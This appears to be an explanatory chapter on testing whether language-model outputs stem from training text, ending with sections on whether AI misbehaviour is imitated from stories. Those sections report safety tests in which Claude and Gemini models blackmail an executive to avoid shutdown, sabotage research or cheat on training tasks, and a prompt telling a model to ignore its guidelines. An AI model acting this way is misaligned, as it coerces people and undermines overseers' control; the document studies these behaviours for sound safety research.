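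Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence, using software that recognizes different names for the same person or place. The largest model they tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, was trained on a corpus called ROOTS. It answered 25 percent of trivia questions correctly when about 10 documents in ROOTS mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer, and more than 55 percent when about 10,000 did.

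These counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one counted document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, 27 percent contained part of that information, and the rest were irrelevant. Counting documents with both names was still better than counting those with one, because the count for either name alone no longer predicted accuracy among questions whose two names rarely occurred together.

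Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared counts with the model's probabilities instead of its accuracy. They paired phrases from each question with phrases from its answer, kept the pairs with similar embeddings, and counted the documents in the Pile that contain both phrases. If a question phrase occurs 1,000 times and 50 documents contain it with the answer, the corpus estimate for that answer is 0.05. They measured the rank correlation between these estimates and the probabilities from Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

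The rank correlation was above 0.35 for trivia questions and above 0.25 for the MMLU questions that depend on knowledge. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in the ranks, so the model's probability depends mostly on other factors. Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation for translation or school mathematics problems and conclude that models rely on generalization for these tasks. The mathematics result is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems.

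Wang and colleagues counted the pairs with the Elasticsearch index from *What's In My Big Data?*, because infini-gram's estimates sometimes missed rare ones.

Later research has extended the correlations to ordinary text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested more than 1,400 model checkpoints. Three simple measures explained up to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities these checkpoints gave to words in new sentences: the word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. But the measures overlap (one version of the similarity measure has a correlation of nearly 0.7 with word frequency), so we can't tell from a good prediction which measure, if any, corresponds to something the model computes. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language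 Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the research on rare facts and argue that standard evaluations hide failures on them.

### Fame as a common cause

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. For a question about when the Space Needle opened, the graph has at least three paths from the building's fame to a correct answer:

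- Fame → more copies of a particular sentence → correct answer
- Fame → more paraphrases and translations → correct answer
- Fame → an answer that is easier to guess → correct answer

The last path needs no text about the fact. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Enrico Fermi, whose Italian name is enough for a model to guess that he was born in Rome.

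A count of exact sentences measures only the first path, but its correlation with accuracy reflects all three. Suppose a model correctly answers 80 percent of questions about famous landmarks and 30 percent of questions about obscure ones. Deleting every exact statement of these facts and retraining might lower the figures to 75 and 28 percent. The gap would shrink only from 50 points to 47, so the counted sentences would explain very little of it.

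Whether paraphrases are a confounder depends on the question. A publisher who wants to know whether its own page influenced the model has to separate that page's effect from the effect of the paraphrases. For someone who only wants to know whether the model learned the fact from its training text, the paraphrases are part of the cause.

Facts that are common in one corpus also tend to be common in others. Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia facts by their document counts in five corpora, including the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, and the rank correlations between corpora ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Counts from C4 would therefore probably predict BLOOM's accuracy almost as well as counts from ROOTS, the corpus BLOOM was trained on. A strong correlation between a model's accuracy and counts from a corpus is therefore not evidence that the developer trained the model on that corpus.

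Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are inherently harder. People who were given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models. This suggests that the questions are not badly worded, but it is little evidence of how easy the answers are to guess, because people could read the text.

One remedy is to compare cases that are alike in everything except the count. Elazar and colleagues did this for BERT, which was trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. For example, the corpus contains "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" but not "Alberta, which has the capital city Edmonton". Both sentences state the same fact, so the fact's fame can't explain a difference in BERT's answers. BERT filled in "Alberta" correctly both times. Across many facts, they estimated that having the exact sentence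 in the corpus raised the rate at which BERT gave the matching answer by only 3 percentage points.

A cruder statistic, how often a name occurs with the subject, mattered more. BERT favored the name that occurs with the subject most often, even in prompts where that name is wrong, such as "Paris is not the capital of". Elazar and colleagues estimate this effect at 18.5 points. Their estimates are valid only if they have measured every confounder, which no one can confirm from data. Their causal graph has no variable for how easily a name gives away the answer. They call unmeasured confounding the "Achilles heel" of studies like theirs.

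### The same sentence in two corpora

*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (Nik Khah, September 2026) examines whether a model gives a sentence a lower loss because it trained on more copies of it. The study keeps the sentence the same and changes the corpus. OLMo 2 and Pythia trained on different corpora, and infini-gram has indexes of both, so Nik Khah could look up how many exact copies each model family had trained on.

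The main test used 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six novels, including *Moby Dick* and *Dracula*. Their counts in OLMo's and Pythia's corpora had a rank correlation of only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* had about a hundred copies in OLMo's corpus and about ten in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories had five in OLMo's and fourteen in Pythia's.

For each sentence, Nik Khah subtracted Pythia's loss from OLMo's and compared the result with the difference in the logarithms of the counts. If copies matter, OLMo should do relatively better on sentences that are relatively common in its corpus. A sentence that is easy to predict is easy for both models, so subtracting the losses largely removes that effect. Nik Khah compared only sentences from the same novel, because OLMo might predict Melville better than Pythia does for reasons unrelated to copies.

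The correlation had the expected sign but was tiny, at −0.08 for the models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for those with 12 or 13 billion. Only the first was statistically significant. Exposure explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the loss difference. Comparing whole novels would have given a correlation of −0.94 for the smaller pair, but that figure rests on only six points and probably reflects differences in how well the two models predict each author's prose.

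Famous lines gave a much clearer signal. Nik Khah took 12 of them, with a median of about 1,200 copies in OLMo's corpus, and tested whether a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model gave them a lower loss than versions with a changed word. The score, which is the probability that a random original has a lower loss than a random altered sentence, was 0.83 for the famous lines and 0.60 for ordinary sentences (0.5 is chance level). But the two-corpus comparison couldn't separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of fame, because lines that are famous in one corpus are also famous in the other. All 12 were more common in OLMo's corpus, and the ratio of the two counts varied far less than for ordinary sentences.

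Nik Khah concludes that the loss is a clear sign of exposure only at counts where exposure and fame go together. The study also explains that altered sentences are a poor control because the author's word fits better than the substitute. The original's tokens were about 1.5 times as probable as the altered version's, whether the original had one copy or a hundred.

The conclusion may be too pessimistic about ordinary text. A weak correlation can come from noisy measurements as well as from a small effect, and this design is noisy because the models use different tokenizers and exact counts miss slightly altered copies. Reporting how much the loss falls for each tenfold increase in copies would separate the size of the effect from the noise. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the advantage of originals over altered sentences grew with the number of copies when Nik Khah pooled ordinary and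 famous lines. That result depends on the same 12 famous lines, but it suggests larger models may show a clearer effect.

### Removing documents and retraining

Kandpal and colleagues tested their correlation by changing the corpus. They chose 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document relevant to those questions from C4. They then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest and compared it with one trained on all of C4. Both models answered the same questions, so a difference in accuracy can't come from how easy the questions are to guess from their wording.

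Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that originally had few, because both models did poorly on those. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a model learns rare facts.

The deletions removed about 30 percent of C4, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues tried to account for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could lower accuracy on those questions too. Training a third model without a random 30 percent of C4 would show how much of the drop came from the missing facts, but the design already requires two complete pretraining runs, and this control would add another. The design also treats exact statements and paraphrases as one group, so a publisher couldn't use it to find out whether a particular page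 mattered.

### Comparing checkpoints before and after

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, avoid retraining by using the checkpoints that EleutherAI saved while training Pythia. The order of the training data is public, so they know which sequences each model trained on between two checkpoints. A model's loss on those sequences would probably have fallen anyway as the model improved, so they subtract the change on held-out text that it never trained on:

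$$\text{effect}=\left(L^{\text{trained}}_{\text{before}}-L^{\text{trained}}_{\text{after}}\right)-\left(L^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{before}}-L^{\text{held-out}}_{\text{after}}\right)$$

Suppose the average loss falls from 2.50 to 2.40 on the sequences and from 2.52 to 2.45 on the held-out text. The first drop is 0.10 and the second is 0.07, so training on the sequences lowered their loss by 0.03. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. Differences in how famous or easy the texts are don't bias the estimate as long as they stay the same between checkpoints and both sets of text would have improved equally without training on the sequences.

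Lesci and colleagues applied it to 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. The effect was strongest right after the model trained on a batch, then faded and leveled off after about 25,000 steps. By the end of the first pass through the data, the effect of many batches was too small to detect, and the most recent batches had the strongest effect. Larger models memorized more, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorization.

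The method takes little compute if the checkpoints are available. Measuring the loss at all 96 checkpoints requires processing about 3.2 billion tokens per model, roughly 1 percent as many as Pythia trained on, and needs no gradients. But it gives an average for sequences that the model trained on at about the same time, not a result for any single text.

Like the tail-patch score, the method measures only the effect of training on a text one more time, which can be close to zero if the model has already learned the text from other copies. Lesci and colleagues reduced this problem by using the Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile.

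### Inserting text at random

The most reliable way to separate the effect of a text's copy count from the effect of its fame is to assign the number of copies at random. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble* with book passages, invented biographies, test questions and other texts. They first removed matching documents from the corpus, then randomly assigned each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

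Some of their book passages came from popular books on Project Gutenberg and some from books that few people download, which allows a direct test of the effect of fame. With the number of copies assigned at random, the smaller model memorized both kinds about equally well, and the larger model did only slightly better on the popular ones. For verbatim memorization in models of this size, the number of copies therefore seems to matter much more than how often people discuss the book.

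A few copies could be enough to have a measurable effect. Accuracy on some benchmarks rose after training on a single copy of the question. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could pick out a missing detail almost every time when the prompt gave the person's other details, but it did much worse when the prompt gave only the name. The number of copies needed also depended on the measurement. On Wikipedia passages, training was detectable from the same model's loss at 4 copies, but the model recited the text verbatim only at 16.

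This looks inconsistent with Nik Khah's result, where the signal was faint even at hundreds of copies. Corpus size probably explains part of the difference. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. Four copies in 100 billion tokens is the same rate as about 160 in OLMo 2's 3.9 trillion. Random assignment also removes much of the noise from comparing two model families.

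A text's effect also depends on when the model trains on it. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model didn't memorize them. It memorized texts inserted only in the last quarter more strongly than texts spread over the whole run. A corpus count doesn't record when the model trained on each copy, so two texts with equal counts may have had very different effects.

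### Many experiments in one training run

Inserting text requires a pretraining run, but one run can serve several studies. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, changing 1.8 percent of the training text in total. The run took 15 days on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $5,800, or $580 per experiment. Bordt and Pawelczyk estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model would need several weeks on 16 such machines. At the same rate, even two weeks would cost about $86,000.

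Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and gave similar results. One again showed that models can complete text they never saw verbatim. In another, inserting benchmark questions and answers four times raised accuracy by about one point, while inserting them 144 times raised it by 19 points.

A new experiment trained a model on invented facts. Every 1,000 steps, a program tested how well the model had learned the facts and adjusted how often they would appear next. This is a good way to find out how much repetition a model needs. However, the resulting counts are not random, because facts that are harder to learn get more copies. Correlating those counts with accuracy could therefore make repetition look useless or even harmful.

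Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect one another. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model, trained it briefly on the data from one experiment and measured the outcomes of all the others. They did the same with common benchmarks. Training on the answers to the easier set of ARC questions raised the score on the harder set by 6.2 points, so researchers couldn't study contamination of the two separately in one run. The ten experiments showed no significant effects on one another, though the check wasn't suitable for the one on verbatim completion. The check also uses short training runs, so it could miss effects that build up slowly. Wei and colleagues checked more directly by training three separate models, each with only one category of inserted text, and got results that matched those of the combined model.

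### A ladder of evidence

The table orders the kinds of evidence by how much they can establish about causes.

| Evidence | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| One match, read in context | The corpus contains these words, and the document does or doesn't support the output. |
| Correlation between counts and results for many outputs | The model does better where the corpus has more matching text. Counts can help predict where it will fail. |
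| Comparison with the fact or sentence held fixed | The factors held fixed don't explain the correlation, though unmeasured ones still might. |
| Change between checkpoints, compared with held-out text | Training on this group of texts made them more probable by this much, on average. |
| Removal and retraining, with a random removal as a control | Models trained this way depend on this group of documents for the output. |
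| Random insertion at several frequencies | This many copies of such a text have this average effect in models and corpora of this size. |

Gradient scores don't have a rung of their own because they only estimate an effect.

Stronger causal evidence doesn't always answer the original question. Suppose a newspaper finds 20 copies of an article in the training corpus of a chatbot that repeats the article's main claim. An insertion experiment might show that 20 copies are enough to teach a similar model a similar claim. Together, the match and the experiment would support the conclusion that the chatbot could have learned the claim from the article. To conclude that it did, the newspaper would need to test a model retrained without those copies and consider every other page that reported the same news.

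## Testing whether an AI behaviour is imitated from training text

In one safety test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 manages email for a fictional company. It finds messages showing that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair, and it sometimes threatens to reveal the affair. The Next Web reported an explanation in its 2026 headline, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI*. People also say that models resist shutdown or claim to be conscious because they read about machines that did.

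This explanation can mean at least three things, and each predicts a different search result:

| Hypothesis | What a search should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copied wording: the model repeats sentences from its training text | Long verbatim matches, several of them from the same document | Only stock phrases match |
| Copied scenario: the model follows a plot from its training text in new words | Documents with the same chain of events, such as an AI that learns a secret about the person shutting it down and uses it | The closest documents share only one element, such as a shutdown |
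| General expectation: the text as a whole taught the model how AIs act, and it acts that way | Many documents in which AIs resist shutdown, but no particular source | AIs in the corpus mostly accept being shut down |

Exact search works for copied wording. Finding a copied scenario requires both BM25 and embedding search, and even these may miss it, since the source could be a story with the same plot about a palace servant and a king rather than an AI. A general expectation about how AIs behave can't be found by searching for a source. The nearest substitute is to draw a random sample of documents about AI and count how often the AIs in them behave that way.

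The behaviour may also come from ordinary planning rather than imitation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript in which a model has the goal of serving American interests. It reasons that it can't do so once it is decommissioned, so it should use the affair as leverage. A model could learn to plan this way from any text about people who want something.

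Later training can also produce behavior that has no precedent in the corpus. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training program strengthens whatever scores well, so the model can learn to cheat by trial and error. Text it read earlier may still affect how it behaves after that. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat on their training tasks went on to misbehave in other ways. Training on documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character eliminated the wider misbehavior. Although the models apparently learned to cheat from rewards, they misbehaved more widely because they had learned from text to associate cheating with bad character.

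### Why finding a precedent proves little

A training corpus of billions of documents almost certainly includes science fiction, news stories about AI and research papers on how AI could go wrong, so it would contain descriptions of scheming machines whether or not the model imitates them.

A search hit is weak evidence that a model is imitating its training text. Suppose, for illustration, that a search has a 99 percent chance of finding a story about a blackmailing AI if the model is imitating such stories, and a 95 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who thought imitation was 50 percent likely should raise that estimate to 51 percent after a hit. If the search finds nothing, they should lower it from 50 to 17 percent, provided that control searches show the search works.

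Finding a behaviour in the training text is more informative when the search also counts a comparison behaviour that the model doesn't show. If AIs blackmail people in 2,000 stories and kill them in 20,000, but the model only blackmails, the number of stories predicts its behaviour poorly. Killing is a bad comparison, though, because safety training may have suppressed it. If the model blackmailed an executive in a test, bribery would be a better comparison, because the model could have bribed the executive in the same test and developers are less likely to have trained against it.

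### A search procedure for behaviors

The following procedure works for any model with a public training corpus:

1. Record the behavior. Save the prompts and outputs, and measure how often the behavior occurs under several phrasings.
2. Write the queries before looking at any results. For copied wording, take long phrases from the outputs. For a copied scenario, summarize the plot in a sentence or two and vary the terms: "robot" and "android" for the AI, "unplug" and "wipe" for the shutdown. For a general expectation, write statements on both sides, such as "the AI refused to be switched off" and "the AI agreed to be switched off".
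3. Search each training stage separately and report matches per billion tokens.
4. Run the same kinds of query for the comparison behavior.
5. Read a random sample of the hits, and note whether the AI really does the thing in question and whether the text is fiction, a warning or a denial. If 30 out of 100 hits are relevant, the true share is probably between 21 and 39 percent.
6. Change the training text and train again.

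Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, carries out much of this procedure, though not the last step. The study asks where chatbots got the habit of saying that, as AI language models, they aren't conscious. It uses small Pythia models and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, because their developers published checkpoints and training text. These are the counts for the phrase "as an AI language model":

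| Corpus | Tokens | Matches per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia's pretraining text) | 383 billion | 0 |
| Dolma 1.7 (stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text) | 2.6 trillion | 0.28 |
| Example conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 | about 0.65 billion | about 2,700 |

Dolma has roughly 700 copies of the phrase and the conversations have roughly 1,700, but Dolma is 4,000 times larger, so the phrase is roughly 10,000 times more frequent in the conversations. Dolma is an imperfect stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, most of which comes from DCLM-baseline. Infini-gram's OLMo 2 index would have been a closer match.

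Šekrst then tested the models at 66 points during pretraining and after several stages of post-training. OLMo 2 did not pick up the denial from the web during pretraining, even after four trillion tokens, though it was expected to because its pretraining text includes chatbot transcripts. The model did learn to write about chatbots. Before post-training, it referred to an AI in the third person about 15 times as often as it spoke as one, and three quarters of the cases where it spoke as one came from prompts to continue a story. After post-training, it spoke as an AI about twice as often as it described one.

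When asked "Are you conscious?", the finished model said no in 23 of 25 samples. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said yes in 19 of 25. The same instruction had produced only 3 yeses just after the model was trained on the example conversations. Something in the later stages of training raised the number, so a search for the source of the "yes" has to cover those stages too. The model also dropped most of its trained self-description when Šekrst left out the markers that show whose turn it is to speak. Researchers should therefore record a behaviour in the format people normally use with the model.

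The comparison between stages is good evidence that post-training made denial the usual answer. It doesn't show that the 1,700 copies were responsible, because post-training also changed much else about the model. Deleting the conversations that contain the phrase and fine-tuning again would test whether they were, and at this size it would take little compute.

### Two behaviors traced to post-training data

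The clearest known case of copied wording is the false knowledge cutoff of August 2023 that OLMo 2 seems to have picked up from its post-training data. This match is much stronger evidence of imitation than finding a story about an evil robot. The date is wrong by eight months, so the model couldn't have inferred it from its pretraining text, and few documents outside the post-training data are likely to give an AI's cutoff date. If the data also contained other cutoff dates, comparing their counts should show why the model gives August 2023. Completing the test would also require knowing what cutoff the 32-billion-parameter model gives, since it was post-trained without such statements, but Liu doesn't report this.

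*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a completed test of this kind on Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Ai2 post-trained on public data. When asked "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?", the model sometimes replies that he did not invent it. No training example says this, and a search for those words would have found nothing useful.

Their search tool, TURF, compares descriptions of the training examples instead of the examples themselves:

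1. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the training data and ten of every response, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code".
2. The program computes embeddings of the descriptions and sorts those of the prompts into 25,000 groups.
3. For a faulty answer, it picks the descriptions that capture the fault and retrieves the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
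4. It counts which kinds of prompt led to those responses, and reports the kind that also fits the prompt behind the faulty answer.

The false denials came from a set of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back against mistaken users. In about 250 of these, the answer rejects the premise of a question like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model had learned to reject questions of this form, whether or not the premise was true. Murray and colleagues then fine-tuned models on different numbers of these examples and found that using fewer reduced the false denials. Adding examples that accept a true premise also reduced them. The models still rejected more than 90 percent of the false premises.

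TURF also linked Tülu 3's habit of answering formally worded questions with computer code to its coding data. Of the 1,000 retrieved descriptions, 831 belonged to examples with formal, elaborate prompts. That count could mislead if formal prompts were common throughout the data. A simpler word count is more convincing because 85 percent of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" are in a single coding dataset.

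These cases suggest starting with the example conversations, and some evidence supports doing the same for larger models. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the stage that uses example conversations. Both behaved similarly on tests of misalignment, refusals and cheating, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little to these behaviours. Google DeepMind warns that other model families and later Gemini models may differ.

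### Changing what a model reads about AI

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so an expectation learned in pretraining could still cause a behavior that appears later. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying only the text about AI. Each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

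Tice and colleagues trained four models. The first trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text filtered to remove documents that mention AI, about 9 percent of the total. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and lectures about AIs, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens. One of these models was given documents in which the AIs misbehave, and the other was given documents in which they consider misbehaving and decide against it. The researchers also made versions that trained on the invented documents only at the very end of training.

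The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a dilemma and offering a good and a bad action. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers generated invented documents for the 2,671 questions based on articles but not for the 1,503 based on textbooks. The table gives the percentage of bad choices. For the results after post-training, the researchers used a prompt telling the model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

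| Text about AI | Pretrained: articles | Pretrained: textbooks | Post-trained: articles | Post-trained: textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74 | 68 | 43 | 38 |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

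The last four rows show that text about AI can change a model's choices, and that much of the effect survives post-training. The third row is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because a model given text about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining ended up making fewer bad choices than one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in post-training.

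The row for removed text comes closest to the popular claim, because it concerns text that people wrote. Its drop from 45 to 31 percent is hard to interpret because the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias toward one position, which may explain some of its bad choices. Every question appears with its options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50 percent. Position bias therefore can't explain the 74 percent in the fourth row.

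The invented documents also resemble the test. For each article question, the researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind, in which an AI faces a similar choice. The improvement on the textbook questions shows that the models learned more than particular answers, but those questions have the same format as the article questions and share many of their themes.

Tice and colleagues also tried ordinary fiction with a kind AI added, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This worked much less well, even with about 880 million tokens. The results therefore fit the idea that the models copy a scenario better than the idea that they form a general expectation about AI, although the researchers note that much of the text in stories is plot and scenery. Each condition had only one training run, and all the models are small.

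OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another on the same amount about bad AIs, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning, without any safety training.

On the two-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On tests based on conversations, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did at least as well as the one trained on neither kind of document. On tests where the model acts through tools, such as coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating, the averages didn't differ significantly. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which training on documents about good AIs led to better behavior than training on documents about bad ones, but even there, the model trained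 on bad AIs behaved no worse than the one trained on neither.

OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents help by making alignment more prominent to the model, however the stories end. It also acknowledges that 340 million tokens may be too few. Even so, this is the best evidence against the idea that training on text about villainous AIs is enough to make a capable model act like them.

### When the remedy is a story

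Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, whether the behavior had spread from another part of training, and whether safety training had left a gap that the model filled with expectations from pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chats, while in the blackmail test the model acts on its own through tools. On their account, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it in line with its pretraining text.

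In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the imitation explanation, because a model that was only reasoning about its goals should behave the same whatever its name. However, safety training taught the model how Claude behaves, so the name Claude may activate that training. The result shows that the safety training is tied to a character, but it does not show where the underlying misbehavior came from.

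The researchers also trained models on invented documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories unrelated to blackmail in which AIs behave well. This training lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Training can reduce a behaviour without reversing its cause. Kutasov and colleagues got an even larger improvement from 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on these conversations, which contain no heroic AI characters, lowered misbehaviour on three similar tests to about 1 percent. This result does not show that Claude blackmailed people because its training text contained too little good advice.

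Anthropic's argument against the other two explanations is also incomplete. It relies on an experiment in which the model's behavior kept improving during reinforcement learning. That experiment used only tasks designed to make the model harmless, so it can't rule out that coding tasks or other work in the full training process encouraged the behavior under study. To test whether that behavior came from the suspect stories, Anthropic would have to pretrain a model without them, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale.

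Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) includes that qualification in the text, but its headline and The Next Web's omit it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes nearly the opposite view, that pretraining has a minor influence on a model's alignment and that both phases of post-training matter much more.

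### Why deleting the examples often fails

One way to test whether the examples found by a search taught the model a behavior is to delete them and train again. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* shows that this test can give the wrong answer.

Gemini 3 Flash has two odd habits that Ai2's Olmo 3 lacks: it blackmails in a version of the test above, and it expresses doubt that the year is 2026. To find the source, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini model on 10,000 of Olmo's training prompts, varying only which model had written the responses. Both habits appeared when the responses came from a larger Gemini model, but largely didn't when the researchers used Olmo's original responses, which came from two other models. Responses from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 didn't produce the habits either.

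The pretrained model and the prompts were the same every time, so pretraining alone can't explain the blackmail. Gemini seems to have learned it from another AI's responses. This is also imitation, but a search for stories about evil machines wouldn't find those responses.

The researchers then narrowed the source down. Only 540 of the 10,000 prompts led either model to play a role, and 734 led to a response that mentioned a date. They tried two changes to each group:

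| Change to the suspect examples | Effect on the habit |
|---|---|
| Replace Gemini's responses with Olmo's | It largely disappears |
| Delete the examples | Almost none |

Replacing the responses to the role-playing prompts removed the blackmail, and replacing those that mentioned dates removed the confusion about the year. Deleting the same examples left both behaviours in place, apparently because the model could still learn them from milder signs in the rest of the data. Replacing the examples also teaches the model what to do instead.

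If a behavior survives the deletion of every suspicious document, those documents may still have been one of its causes. Replacing them with examples of different behavior is a better test, though it measures something slightly different, because the replacements also affect the model.

The examples that led to blackmail also didn't look as if they would. The researchers think Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with a role, which would make these examples ordinary role-play. In another run, Gemini's responses to just 89 prompts raised the blackmail rate. Most of those prompts were requests that one of the models had refused.

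One weakness is that Olmo rarely notices the opportunity for blackmail, so it may look well behaved only because it is less capable. This matters less for the fine-tuned Gemini models. The one trained on Olmo's responses noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, and was the least likely to resort to blackmail when it noticed.

Reading a dataset is generally an unreliable way to predict how training on it will affect a model's behavior. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to predict whether training on a fine-tuning dataset would cause broad misbehavior, and the models did poorly when simply prompted. A more elaborate method did well above chance. Removing the examples it flagged from real datasets usually improved models' choices on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

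### A corpus without consciousness

This problem is hardest when a model says it is conscious, because human writing is full of first-person accounts of experience. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) gives evidence that certain prompts lead models to report experiences, but notes that the models may be drawing on literature, dialogue and introspective writing. Searching the corpus for chatbots that claim to be conscious would miss nearly all of these sources, and searching for humans describing their own experience would return a large part of the corpus.

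The most direct test would be to pretrain a model on text that never mentions consciousness and see whether the model still describes something like consciousness. A group of researchers has proposed training such a model with about a trillion parameters, at an estimated computing cost of $3 million to $30 million. They have not trained it, and are still deciding what to filter out and how to test the result. Another researcher has trained models of about 3 billion parameters and plans final versions with about 8 billion, but is first trying to make the filter reliable. Neither project had published results when its organizers described it.

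Filtering the training text is the main difficulty. Deleting the word "consciousness" is easy, but novels describe people wondering, remembering and pretending on almost every page. A filter strict enough to remove these descriptions also removes so much ordinary writing that the model may no longer understand the questions. Even a well-filtered model can't answer "Are you conscious?" if the word "conscious" never appeared in its training text. The researcher with the smaller models plans to check instead whether those models share people's odd intuitions about experience, such as the feeling that one can doubt what an experience means but not that one is having it.

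The project also needs a comparison, and one suggestion is to train a second model on text that never mentions a different abstract idea, such as love. If both models reinvent their missing ideas equally well, the result shows how much a model can reconstruct from the surrounding text, and gives no special reason to think it is conscious.
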